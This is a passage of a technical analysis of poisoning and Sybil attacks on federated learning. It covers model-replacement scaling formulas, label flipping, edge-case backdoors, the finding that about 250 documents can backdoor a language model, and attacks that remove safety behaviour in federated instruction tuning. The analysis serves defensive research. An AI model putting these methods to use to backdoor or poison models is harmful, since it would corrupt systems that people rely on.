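of all clients. The same fraction applies if the attacker takes over existing clients instead of adding new ones, but the number is a little lower because each takeover also removes an honest client. Out of 1,000 clients with ten balanced classes, 91 would be enough.

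Attackers would often want to corrupt rare classes. Fung and colleagues tested attackers who labelled intrusions as normal traffic in KDDCup, a dataset of network traffic records. About 20% of the data is normal, and each kind of intrusion makes up about 2% on average, but some classes have as few as five examples among 494,020. If 1,000 honest clients shared this data equally, their combined examples of such a class would equal about a hundredth of one client's data, and a single Sybil dedicated to that class would outweigh them by about a hundred to one.

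Uneven data can further reduce the number of Sybils needed. If only one of the 1,000 honest clients holds the target class, two Sybils are enough, as in the MNIST experiment. If no honest client holds the class, the Sybils have no honest influence to outweigh.

The attackers in Tolpegin and colleagues' study needed half of the clients for a majority because they kept all their honest data. If a malicious client has ten balanced classes and flips the labels of one, it uses only a tenth of its training on the attack. Each dedicated Sybil in the calculation has ten times as much influence as that client, but may be easier to spot because its updates reflect a single class, while honest clients' updates reflect ten.

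The tenfold advantage is also exact only when each client takes a single training step per round. If a Sybil takes many steps, its copy of the model soon learns to classify all its 1s as 7s, and further steps on those images change it very little. The attacker may then need more than 101 Sybils, though it could choose its updates directly instead of training.

### Declared dataset sizes

These counts apply only if all clients have equal weight, but federated averaging weights clients by the number of examples they report. Suppose each of the 1,000 honest clients holds 600 images, and 60,000 of the 600,000 total belong to the target class. A single Sybil that claims 60,001 images, all of that class, would have a majority of the weight on it. Ten Sybils could do the same by claiming 6,001 images each, which might attract less attention.

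*Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) calls this a weight attack and describes two versions. The attacker can hold as much data as an ordinary client and claim far more, or hold very little and claim an ordinary amount. The second version suits an attacker with few genuine images. A Sybil with ten mislabelled scans can claim 600, which would not look unusual, and get the same weight as a client that really has 600.

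*Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (2025) proposes that the aggregator estimate each client's dataset size from the gradients it uploads. When clients misreported their data, the shared model performed an average of 3.17% better with this method than with four common aggregation methods. But a Sybil that can send any gradients might be able to distort the estimate too.

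The aggregator could also ignore the reported sizes and average all updates equally, as Tolpegin and colleagues do. Clients then gain nothing by overstating their sizes, but honest clients can lose influence on a rare class. Suppose one hospital has 5,000 scans of a rare disease, and each Sybil could plausibly claim at most 500. The attacker needs eleven Sybils to outweigh the hospital if the aggregator weights clients by size, but only two if it weights them equally.

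### Random selection

In the MNIST experiment, every client took part in every round. If the aggregator selects only a few clients each round, the Sybils' share of influence varies, and they may have a majority in some rounds without having one overall.

Take the federation with ten balanced classes again, and suppose that 5% of its clients are Sybils dedicated to one class. This is well below the 9.2% in the earlier calculation. If the aggregator selects ten clients a round, the probability that at least one is a Sybil is

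$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40 .$$

One Sybil in a round is enough for a majority of the influence on the target class, because it has a class influence of 1 and the nine honest clients together have 0.9. The Sybils therefore have the majority in about 40% of rounds, although the honest clients have almost twice as much influence on the class when averaged over all rounds.

Larger rounds make such leads less common. If the aggregator selects 50 clients, the attacker needs at least five Sybils among them for a majority, which happens in about 10% of rounds. With 1,000 clients a round, the attacker would need 91 Sybils but could expect only 50, so a majority would practically never happen.

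The value of a temporary lead depends on how long its effects last. In the experiments of Tolpegin and colleagues, the aggregator picked five of the 50 clients each round, and the model usually recovered soon after a bad round. When malicious clients took part only in the first 75 of 200 rounds, the final model recognised the attacked class about as well as it would have without an attack.

Late rounds mattered much more. When at least one of the five clients in the last round was malicious, the final model's accuracy on the attacked class averaged 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than when all five were honest. An attacker who doesn't know when training will end has to keep its clients in the federation and hope that the aggregator selects enough of them near the end.

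The attacker can improve those odds by being available more often than honest clients. Google's Gboard, for example, trains only on phones that are plugged in and connected to WiFi, so many honest phones are unavailable during the day. An attacker can leave its devices plugged in all the time. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this by raising the probability that each selected client was malicious to between 60% and 90%. When at least 10% of all clients were malicious, higher availability did more damage, and accuracy on the attacked class could fall by more than 20 points. With fewer malicious clients, availability made little difference because there were too few of them to fill the places in each training round.

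### More malicious clients or more identities?

An attacker can gain influence by taking over more genuine clients or by creating more fake identities for each one. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, varied the two separately. They started with 50 genuine clients, all of which took part in every round. If a fraction $m$ of them are malicious and each creates $v$ Sybils, the number of Sybils is

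$$50 \times m \times v .$$

By default, 40% of the clients were malicious, and each malicious client created five Sybils. The attacker thus controlled 20 genuine clients and 100 Sybils, or 120 of the 150 identities in the federation.

Each Sybil altered the pixels in some of its images of 7s and kept the correct label. It chose the alterations so that training on these images would move the shared model towards one that classifies 1s as 7s. A Sybil can therefore influence the model's predictions on 1s without holding any images of 1s, and counting mislabelled images would not detect it.

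Adding malicious clients and adding Sybils per client both made the attack more successful and modestly reduced accuracy on other images. Zhu and colleagues found that adding malicious clients had the more immediate effect, which they attribute to the extra genuine data helping the attacker work out which way to push the model. But their tests also changed the attacker's share of all identities by very different amounts. Raising the share of malicious clients from 4% to 40%, with five Sybils each, increased the attacker's share of identities from 20% to 80%. Raising the number of Sybils per malicious client from five to nine, with 40% of clients malicious, increased it only from 80% to 87%. The first change might have had more effect even if the extra data didn't help.

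The study also reveals little about where the threshold lies. In the weakest attack, two malicious clients created ten Sybils against 48 honest clients. If the digits were about equally common, the honest clients together had about as much influence over 1s as five clients that held only 1s, so ten Sybils of equal weight could have outweighed them. It is unclear whether the weights were equal, because the aggregator weighted clients by dataset size and the paper does not state what sizes the Sybils reported. Each malicious client altered only 32 images.

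Controlling a large majority of identities did not guarantee complete success either. When the attacker controlled 80% of the identities and the data was very unevenly distributed, the attack made the model misclassify 92% of the targeted images in MNIST, 80% in Fashion-MNIST and 64% in CIFAR-10.

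## Can an attacker succeed with fewer clients?

If the aggregator averages updates without limiting their size, a single client can decide the outcome of a round by scaling up its update. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) calls this model replacement.

### Model replacement

The attacker starts from the current model $w_t$ and trains a model $w^*$ that behaves as they want. If the attacker's client $a$ has $n_a$ of the round's $n$ examples, it sends

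$$\Delta_{a,t} = \frac{n}{n_a}\,(w^* - w_t).$$

The aggregator multiplies this by $n_a/n$, which leaves exactly $w^* - w_t$. The next shared model is therefore

$$w_{t+1} = w^* + \sum_{k \ne a} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_{k,t}.$$

The new global model is the attacker's model plus whatever the honest clients contributed in that round. Late in training they contribute little, because the model already fits most of their data and the remaining differences between their updates largely cancel out.

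For example, suppose 100 clients have equal weight and one parameter is 2.00. The attacker controls one client and wants the parameter to be 1.50, so that client sends an update of 100 × (−0.50) = −50. The other 99 clients each send +0.01, which adds 0.0099 to the average. The parameter becomes 1.5099, even though the attacker has only 1% of the weight.

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) gives the multiplier in this form, with dataset sizes. An attacker who doesn't know the sizes can raise the multiplier from round to round and check whether the new model has the backdoor. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, a multiplier that was too small still had a considerable effect, and one that was too large did not ruin the model.

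The main image experiment used CIFAR-10 and 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The attacker tried to make the model classify cars with some unusual feature, such as racing stripes, as birds. One malicious client, selected in one round, immediately raised the success rate to almost 100% without changing accuracy on other images. Without scaling, the same attempt failed. When attackers could take part repeatedly, 1% of clients using scaling did as well as 20% using data poisoning. A second experiment trained a model to predict the next word in posts by about 80,000 Reddit users, and eight malicious clients were enough for a 50% success rate. The paper says in one place that data poisoning would need 400 malicious clients to match this, and in another that it would need 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000.

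The backdoors faded as honest clients kept training, and those the attacker planted late lasted longest. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) found that scaling malicious updates by 5 and by 10 raised the success rate only slightly and lowered the model's accuracy.

These backdoor experiments are an imperfect test of the majority-influence requirement, because only the attacker held images with the unusual features. If the target is "cars with racing stripes", honest clients had no influence on it, so any attacker had a majority. Yet a single malicious client that did not scale its update failed, presumably because training on honest clients' images of other cars also affects how the model classifies striped ones.

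### One client and one image

Bhagoji and colleagues tested scaling on an ordinary image. They divided Fashion-MNIST evenly among ten clients, one of them malicious, and tried to make the model misclassify one picture of a sandal as a sneaker. The malicious client trained on that picture with the false label and multiplied its update by ten. By the fourth round, the shared model assigned the false label 99% probability, and it later performed well on other images.

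They also tried data poisoning without scaling. The malicious client added 1,000 copies of the sandal, labelled as a sneaker, to its training data, and the attack had no effect. This agrees with the requirement, because the mislabelled copies were clearly outnumbered. The training set contains about 6,000 sandals, so the nine honest clients held about 5,400 of them.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that the attacker of Bhagoji and colleagues must take part in every round to keep the model wrong. Bhagoji and colleagues reply that Bagdasaryan's attack, which replaces the whole model, is ineffective until training has nearly converged, while their own attack boosts only the malicious part of the update and can start at once.

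An attacker does not always need to scale its update if the aggregator uses something other than an average. When Bhagoji and colleagues replaced the average with the median, which takes the middle of the values proposed for each parameter, their one malicious client sent an unscaled update, and the model gave the false label a probability close to 90% in 11 of 14 rounds. The majority-influence requirement applies to averaging, and a different rule can make it easier for one client to succeed.

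### Dictator clients

Alipour and Amiri (2025), in *Power to the Clients*, describe an attacker that wants to erase what every other client has taught the model. They call it a dictator. It keeps a private copy of the model, trained only on its own data, and in each round it works out what the others did in the previous round and cancels it. Write $u_t$ for the private model at the start of round $t$. Their formula for the dictator's update then simplifies to

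$$u_{t+1} - w_t ,$$

which is model replacement in every round, with the private model as the target. The multiplier is missing only because their aggregator adds updates up instead of averaging them. The honest clients' latest contribution always survives, since the dictator can cancel it only one round later.

Alipour and Amiri gave each of five clients two of the ten MNIST digits. In ordinary training, the model reached between 66% and 96% accuracy on the clients' digits. When the client with 0s and 1s became a dictator, the model's accuracy was 99.6% on those digits and zero on the other eight. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10. The attack still worked when one randomly chosen client dropped out of every round. It fails if every client attempts it, because they cancel one another's contributions and the model gets steadily worse.

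One client in five therefore defeated honest clients that held the only correct examples of eight classes. If "influence" means how strongly a client moves the model, the dictator had more of it than the others, and the requirement is true almost by definition. The requirement helps predict attacks only if influence means something the aggregator can count beforehand, such as clients or examples, but scaling refutes that version of it.

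### What a limit on size changes

Norm bounding removes most of the advantage of scaling. Suppose that $N$ clients with equal weight take part in a round, $S$ of them are Sybils, and the aggregator shrinks every update longer than $M$ to length $M$. The Sybils' combined effect on the model is greatest when all their updates have length $M$ and point the same way, so

$$\left\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k \in A} \Delta_{k,t} \right\| \;\le\; \frac{S\,M}{N}.$$

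In the earlier example with 100 clients, a limit of 1 would shrink the attacker's −50 to −1. The parameter would move from 2.00 to 1.9999 instead of 1.5099. To lower it by 0.50 in a single round, the attacker would need 50 Sybils.

The limit applies to each round, so a few Sybils can still build up a large shift over many rounds if the honest clients don't undo it. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, measured how tight the limit has to be. They used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer, and trained on the digits of 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by certain people as 1s. One malicious client took part in every round, knew the limit and used all of it.

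| Limit on each update | Largest shift by one attacker per round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | Attack works |
| 5 | 0.17 | Attack works |
| 3 | 0.10 | Attack largely fails |

In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit of 3 hardly affected honest training. Under that limit, two attackers per round could together move the model by up to 0.20, more than the 0.17 that was enough for one attacker under the looser limit.

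Sun and colleagues let honest clients keep correctly labelled examples of the targeted 7s, which makes this a fairer test than the striped cars. But in one set of runs, the target was about 300 images by 30 writers. With 30 of 3,383 clients in each round, at least one of those writers would take part in only about a quarter of the rounds, while the attacker took part in all of them. Honest clients heavily outnumbered the attacker on 7s in general, but the attacker usually had a majority on the particular 7s it was attacking. An attacker who chooses a narrower target faces less honest influence, and the requirement doesn't specify how narrowly to define a class. The attack became harder when Sun and colleagues widened the target to more writers.

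Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested their attack with a limit on the size of each client's update. With 1,000 clients in a round, it remained effective for some trigger sentences if the attacker controlled at least 50 of them. At a limit of 15, 50 Sybils can shift a plain average by 50 × 15 / 1,000 = 0.75. For five variants of one trigger sentence, the backdoored model was between about 0.33 and 1.12 away from the shared model before scaling, so 50 clients were plausibly enough for some sentences but not others.

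Similarly, clipping stopped a single dictator, but three dictators among the five clients still took over the model. With two dictators, the results differed by dataset. On CIFAR-10, the model learned something about the data of two of the three honest clients. On MNIST, it scored 0.4%, 10.6% and 0.0% on the honest clients' digits. The two dictators were a minority of the clients, but each digit appeared in only one honest client's data, so the dictators outweighed the honest influence on every class by two to one. Alipour and Amiri do not report how clipping affects accuracy when nobody attacks, so clipping itself may account for some of the lost accuracy.

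Fung and colleagues in effect assume a limit like this when they exclude scaled updates. Their requirement then depends on how close the limit is to the length of an ordinary update. In the federation of 1,000 honest clients with ten balanced classes, 101 Sybils dedicated to one class were enough for a majority. That number falls to 67 if the limit lets each Sybil push 1.5 times as hard as an honest client that held only that class, and to 21 if it lets each push five times as hard.

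Even a perfectly fitted limit would leave Sybils one advantage. In the simplified model of label flipping, Sybils that train on false labels push with a force of $I_A(1-p)$, which weakens as the shared model comes to agree with them. A Sybil that writes its own updates need not ease off. It can send in every round the update that training would produce when the model is completely wrong. The honest clients still push back with $I_H\,p$, so the two sides balance when

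$$p = \frac{I_A}{I_H}$$

and the false label wins as soon as $I_A$ exceeds half of $I_H$. Against ten honest clients that hold the class, six Sybils that train normally would bring $p$ to 6/16, or 0.375, and fail. Six that never ease off would bring it to 0.6. This is a calculation from a simplified model and not an experimental result, but it suggests that the requirement is accurate only for Sybils that really train on their false labels. The threat model of Fung and colleagues doesn't restrict them to that.

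### Flipping labels with a minority

Attackers who only change labels are the best test of the requirement, because normal training limits their updates. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the attacked class lost at each share of malicious clients in three attacks by Tolpegin and colleagues.

| Relabelled class | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
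| Dogs as cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Trousers as dresses (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 42.0 |
| Shirts as T-shirts (Fashion-MNIST) | −1.0 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 39.0 | 43.4 |

The attack on trousers was incomplete even at 50%, when the model still recognised more than half of them.

When 20 of the 50 clients (40%) are malicious, random selection gives the attacker a majority in only 31% of rounds. The model still recognised no dogs in any of the ten runs at 40%, although honest clients should have outnumbered malicious ones in the last round of most runs. Chance majorities therefore do not explain the attack's complete success against dogs. For both dogs and cats, the attack succeeded with a minority of malicious clients.

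Timing explains some of the other damage. With 10% malicious clients, the final model recognised 89.6% of coats if everyone in the last round was honest, but only 51.5% if at least one participant was malicious. In the second case, usually just one of the five participants was malicious, with a fifth of the weight. This may have been enough because, in the simplified model, honest clients correct the trained model in proportion to its error. They therefore do little to counter an attack until the damage is done, and after the last round they can't repair it. In earlier rounds, accuracy on the attacked class could rise by 40 to 60 points when a round had three or four fewer malicious participants than the one before.

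The majority condition describes the long-run outcome of the contest between the two sides. An attacker who needs the model to be wrong at only one moment can succeed without a majority of clients.

### Share or absolute number

All these results measure the attacker by a share of clients or of examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenges that measure for large language models. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training text. Each contained the start of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller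 models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the necessary share fell more than 20-fold while the number of documents stayed the same. If the attacker had needed a fixed share of 0.1%, as earlier work assumed, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of this length.

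Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned finished models to answer harmful requests containing a trigger, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later safety training that commercial models receive.

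The result doesn't contradict the majority-influence requirement, because the clean text had almost no influence on how the model responds to the trigger phrase. Clean documents without the phrase don't teach the model what should follow it, so adding more of them does little to oppose the attack. In a label-flipping attack, by contrast, doubling the number of correctly labeled 1s doubles the number of mislabeled ones the attacker needs.

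Training in one place also differs from federated training in how often poison reaches the model. Both involve averaging, since a language model learns from batches in which a poisoned document is one of many. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. When they put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total. A large training run has many thousands of steps, so 250 scattered documents will mostly fall into different ones. The federations of Tolpegin and colleagues trained for only 200 rounds, and a single client with 250 poisoned examples would deliver them all together in the few rounds it joined. If a constant number applies to backdoors in federated learning, it may be a number of poisoned rounds rather than of documents or clients, but the experiments of Tolpegin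 and colleagues can't settle this.

The share of clients the attacker controls is therefore the better measure when honest data opposes the attack, and the absolute number may be better when it doesn't. If the attacker can scale updates without limit, one client is enough.

### Where a majority is needed

The requirement on the number of clients holds approximately for label flipping under plain averaging, if clients are weighted by their influence on the target class. This assumes that the Sybils train normally, the model can easily tell the two classes apart, and training continues long enough for honest clients to repair temporary damage.

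The rule that an attacker must exceed honest clients' influence on the target class fails for model replacement and dictator attacks when the aggregator doesn't limit the size of updates, and a loose limit only weakens these attacks. The rule is also unreliable for classes that the model confuses easily and for attackers who happen to take part in the last round. It doesn't apply to backdoors on inputs that honest clients don't have, because there is no honest influence to exceed, or to untargeted attacks, because they have no target class.

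## Why must honest clients hold data for every class?

Class coverage is the last of the four assumptions behind FoolsGold. If $h_c$ is the number of honest clients that hold correctly labelled examples of class $c$, the requirement is

$$h_c \ge 1 \quad \text{for every class } c .$$

Fung and colleagues argue that without honest clients who hold data for a class, the model could not learn anything about that class, so no defence that relies on clients' contributions could protect it. Their 2020 experiments usually meet this requirement with the minimum of one honest client per class, so there are ten honest clients for the ten digits, 23 for the 23 classes of network traffic and 50 for the 50 classes of Amazon reviews.

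The stated reason is a little too strong. A model can learn a good deal about a class that no honest client holds. Sybils can teach it that 1s are 7s, for example, but the aggregator cannot tell whether what they teach is true.

### The same updates from honest and dishonest clients

Suppose that only one clinic in a federation has scans labelled "tumour". In one case, the clinic is honest and the scans show tumours. In the other, the clinic is lying, the scans show a harmless growth, and no honest client has a scan of a tumour. The images and labels are the same in both cases, so training on them produces the same updates in every round. An aggregation rule that receives only updates must therefore produce the same model, which will be right in one case and wrong in the other. Randomizing the rule doesn't help, because a rule that accepts the clinic's label with probability $q$ is right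 with probability $q$ in the first case and $1-q$ in the second, so in one of them it is right at most half the time.

The class coverage assumption rules out the second case, but it does not settle disputes between clients. Suppose a second clinic has scans of the same growth and labels them "harmless", while other honest clients supply typical examples of both classes. Coverage now holds whichever clinic is lying, and the updates are still the same either way. The assumption is necessary but not sufficient for a defence based on contributions.

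FoolsGold also relies on Sybils resembling one another more than honest clients do, so it has no such similarity to detect when the attacker has only one client. Fung and colleagues found that the defence performed worst in that case, and in a test on network traffic it penalised an honest client for supposedly colluding with the attacker.

To break the tie, the aggregator needs information from outside the updates. It could test the model on its own scans of the disputed growth, if it had any with reliable labels, but Fung and colleagues assume that it has no such validation data. Validation data would also have to cover the class, so this moves the coverage requirement from the clients to the aggregator. The aggregator may struggle to meet it too, because *Attack of the Tails* points out that a clean dataset representative of everyone's data raises the privacy concerns that federated learning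 is supposed to avoid. Alternatively, with the clinic's permission, an independent expert could inspect some of its scans.

### One honest holder looks like an outlier

Class coverage requires only one honest client with data for each class, but many aggregation rules would exclude that client's update. The federation in which each client holds examples of only one digit shows why, even when there is no attacker.

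In the simple digit classifier, a client proposes to change the weight linking pixel $j$ to class $c$ in proportion to $(y_c - p_c)\,x_j$, averaged over its images. At the start of training, the model gives every digit a probability of 0.1. Take a pixel whose average brightness is 0.8 in images of 1s and 0.4 in images of the other digits. With a learning rate of 1, the client that holds the 1s proposes to raise the pixel's weight for class 1 by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Each of the other nine proposes to lower it by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The average is

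$$\frac{0.72 - 9 \times 0.04}{10} = 0.036 ,$$

so the model correctly begins to treat brightness there as evidence of a 1. The median is −0.04, which moves the weight the wrong way. The same thing happens with every digit. Nine of the ten clients have no examples of it and can only propose to lower its weights or leave them alone, so the median never raises any weight at all.

Rules based on distance have a similar problem. Multi-Krum adds up each update's distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the assumed number of attackers. It discards the $f$ updates with the highest totals and averages the rest. Suppose ten honest updates all lie at distance 1 from one another, and two Sybils send identical updates at distance 1 from all the honest ones. With $n = 12$ and $f = 2$, each total covers eight neighbours. An honest client's total is 8, but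 a Sybil's is only 7 because the other Sybil is at distance zero. Multi-Krum therefore discards two honest clients, which held the round's only correct examples of two digits. Real distances are less regular, but Fung and colleagues observed the same tendency to remove honest clients.

An experiment in *Attack of the Tails* shows that Krum can reject an honest client with unusual data. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 90 clients and gave one of them 588 extra, correctly labelled pictures of aeroplanes in the livery of WOW, an airline that does not appear in the dataset. Krum rejected an attacker who labelled Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, but it also rejected the honest client, and the final model recognised WOW planes poorly. Under plain averaging, the model learned from both clients.

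In another test, the researchers divided the Southwest images between the attacker and ten honest clients. Krum never selected any of these clients. Multi-Krum sometimes did, but only when several of the honest ones happened to take part in the same round. These rules thus need several honest clients with the same unusual data to participate at the same time.

### How many honest holders are enough?

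Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, worked out how much overlap the honest clients need. They consider $n$ participants, up to $f$ of which may behave arbitrarily (the paper writes $t$ for $f$), with $n > 2f$. Each participant $i$ has a cost function $Q_i(w)$, which in federated learning would be the loss of model $w$ on the client's true data. The aggregator aims to find a model that minimises the total cost of the honest clients, without knowing which clients are honest.

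The condition is called 2f-redundancy. It holds if, for every group $S$ of at least $n-f$ clients and every smaller group $\hat S$ of at least $n-2f$ clients within it,

$$\bigcap_{i \in \hat S} \arg\min_w Q_i(w) \;=\; \arg\min_w \sum_{i \in S} Q_i(w) .$$

The left-hand side is the set of models that are best for each client in the smaller group, and the right-hand side is the set that are best for the larger group as a whole. The condition therefore means that any $n-2f$ clients hold enough information to determine the answer for everyone. The number is $n-2f$ because the aggregator can look for $n-f$ clients that agree, but up to $f$ of those may be malicious.

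Gupta and Vaidya prove that, if the cost functions are convex and differentiable and have finite minima, the aggregator can always achieve its goal if and only if $2f$-redundancy holds. The same $2f$ appears in error-correcting codes, which can repair $f$ corrupted symbols only if any two codewords differ in at least $2f+1$ places. To protect a single bit against one error, for example, a sender has to send it three times.

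In a small example, five clients must find two parameters whose correct values are 2 and 3, and at most one client is malicious.

| Client | True cost function |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $(w_1-2)^2$ |
| 3 | $(w_1-2)^2 + (w_2-3)^2$ |
| 4 and 5 | $(w_2-3)^2$ |

With $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, any three clients must determine both parameters. They do, because only two clients lack information about each parameter. Suppose client 1 lies and reports $(w_1-9)^2$. The aggregator looks for four clients such that the same answer is best for every three of them. Only clients 2 to 5 qualify, and their answer is (2, 3).

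If client 3 had information about only the second parameter, only clients 1 and 2 would have information about the first. The aggregator could then choose clients 2 to 5, who support (2, 3), or clients 1, 3, 4 and 5, who support (9, 3). Both groups are consistent, so the aggregator could not tell whether client 1 or client 2 was lying, as with two clinics that disagree. The proof that redundancy is necessary uses this kind of tie. If the data of $n-2f$ clients fit two answers, the aggregator receives the same reports whether one group of $f$ clients is lying or another.

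Applied to classes, the result means that the federation must still have an honest holder of each class after losing any $f$ of its honest clients:

$$h_c \ge f + 1 .$$

Class coverage is the special case of this condition with no attackers. The federation with one digit per client fails once $f$ is 1. The condition resembles the majority-influence requirement because a class is safe when its honest holders outnumber the Sybils.

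An attacker with unlimited Sybils can make $f$ larger than any $h_c$, so no amount of overlap would protect the federation against every possible attack. FoolsGold can succeed only against Sybils that behave in a particular way. More overlap might even make it less effective, because honest clients with the same data should send similar updates. But when Fung and colleagues gave every honest client a uniform mixture of classes, random training batches still made the clients' updates different enough for the defence to work.

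Real federations rarely meet the formal condition exactly, because no single model is ideal for every client and neural networks don't have convex cost functions. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) describes a looser version, $(2f, \epsilon)$-redundancy, under which the smaller group's answer only has to be close to the larger group's. It also cites the view that redundancy "occurs naturally" in many applications, including distributed learning. This is plausible when clients hold similar samples of the same data, but not when only one client has data for a class.

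Without redundancy, Gupta and Vaidya still offer a weaker guarantee if losses are never negative and malicious clients are in the minority. Their algorithm finds a model whose total loss over all but at most $f$ of the honest clients is no higher than the lowest total loss any model could achieve over all of them. The guarantee does not protect the clients left out, so if ten honest clients hold one digit each and one malicious client joins them, the aggregator could satisfy it with a model that never recognises 4s.

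### Rare inputs inside a covered class

A class may have thousands of honest holders and still include inputs that none of them has seen. In the white-pixel backdoor of Fung and colleagues, all ten digits had an honest holder, but MNIST digits never reach the bottom-right corner, so that pixel has brightness $x_j = 0$ in every honest image. A client's update to each of the pixel's weights is proportional to $x_j$. Apart from any weight decay, honest training therefore leaves those weights unchanged, and the Sybils can set them without opposition.

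*Attack of the Tails* does the same with natural inputs. It defines these "edge cases" as inputs whose probability under the data distribution is at most some small $p$. The researchers chose examples that were missing from five standard datasets but belonged to classes the models already handled.

| Dataset | Clients | Rare inputs | False label | Rare examples for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
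| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | Southwest Airlines planes | Truck | 784 |
| EMNIST digits | 3,383 | 7s from old Swedish church records | 1 | 66 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | People in traditional Cretan costume | A random class | 268 |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 1,948 | Praise for the director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative | 200 |
| Reddit posts | 80,000 | Sentences about Athens | An unflattering next word | 100 |

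The researchers produced the 784 aeroplane images from 196 photographs by rotating them. They conclude that such attacks can succeed if 0.5% to 1% of clients are malicious, even when the attacker changes only its training data and does not scale its updates.

They also gave honest clients some of the rare examples with correct labels. The attack weakened on all five tasks as the honest clients' share of these examples grew, which is expected if coverage matters at this finer level. It remained fairly strong when honest clients held half of the examples.

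However, an equal share of the examples doesn't mean equal influence. In the Reddit experiment, the "half" setting had 40,000 correct sentences spread over 80,000 clients. Each round used ten clients, so it included about five correct sentences on average. The attacker had 100 false sentences and joined every tenth round, an average of ten per round. With 72,000 correct sentences, the honest average was still only nine. By this rough count, the attacker outweighed the honest clients on these sentences in both settings.

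*Attack of the Tails* offers a theoretical explanation for why ordinary examples provide so little protection. Suppose an attacker can fool a trained network by slightly altering some rare inputs. The paper shows that it could instead change the weights of one layer so that the network makes the same mistakes on the unaltered inputs. If $\Delta$ is the change to the weights and $x$ is what the layer receives, the attacker needs

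$$\Delta\,x = 0 \ \text{ for every ordinary input,}$$

and whatever output it likes for the rare ones. The ordinary data then give no sign that anything has changed. The proof requires the layer's inputs to be linearly independent across all the examples, which is possible only if the layer receives at least as many numbers as there are examples. Few practical networks meet this condition, but the experiments agree with the general idea. Larger models were easier to backdoor than smaller ones.

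It is impractical to strengthen class coverage by requiring honest examples of every kind of input an attacker might choose, because the number of kinds grows too quickly. Ten classes and twenty yes-or-no features, such as "has racing stripes" or "is at night", give 10 × 2²⁰ combinations, or about 10.5 million. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so it would cover less than 0.5% of these combinations. Many combinations would be absurd or harmless, but the attacker needs only one that is realistic and harmful. Triggers based on meaning are still being studied. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), for example, presents a semantics-aware backdoor attack.

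### Coverage without classes

A language model technically has classes, since it predicts the next token from a fixed vocabulary. Honest text will contain nearly all of those tokens, but their presence is weak evidence of how the model will answer a request for help with a crime. Coverage would have to mean that honest clients hold suitable responses to every kind of request, and nobody has a complete list of those kinds.

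Instruction tuning trains a language model on pairs of instructions and responses so that it learns to follow instructions. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) tested an attack in which malicious clients train normally on harmful instructions paired with compliant answers. The clients can take these pairs from public safety datasets or have another language model write them, so fake clients with no genuine data can carry out the attack.

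The researchers used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 model. Seven honest clients held real conversations between users and chatbots, taken from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. Three malicious clients held harmful pairs, either taken from Beavertails or generated by a language model. Each client had 500 examples, and three of the ten clients took part in each of 100 rounds. Another model then judged what percentage of responses to harmful instructions were safe.

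| | LMSYS-Chat, Beavertails | LMSYS-Chat, generated | WildChat, Beavertails | WildChat, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.2 | 66.2 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Attack, plain averaging | 26.0 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 5.8 |
| Attack, best of six robust rules | 27.9 | 16.7 | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| Attack, then training on data from another model | 84.2 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 72.5 |

The robust rules helped only slightly by this measure. The paper's abstract reports a maximum improvement of 4 percentage points, but the detailed results include a gain of 5.4 points on it and 15 points on a cruder test that checks the responses for set phrases.

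The attackers were a minority of the clients, but probably not of the clients that influenced how the model responded to harmful requests. Together they held 1,500 harmful pairs. To match that number with refusals, the honest clients would have needed one in about 43% of their 3,500 conversations, which is unlikely in ordinary chat logs. The attack may therefore be consistent with the majority-influence requirement, if "class" means the set of harmful requests.

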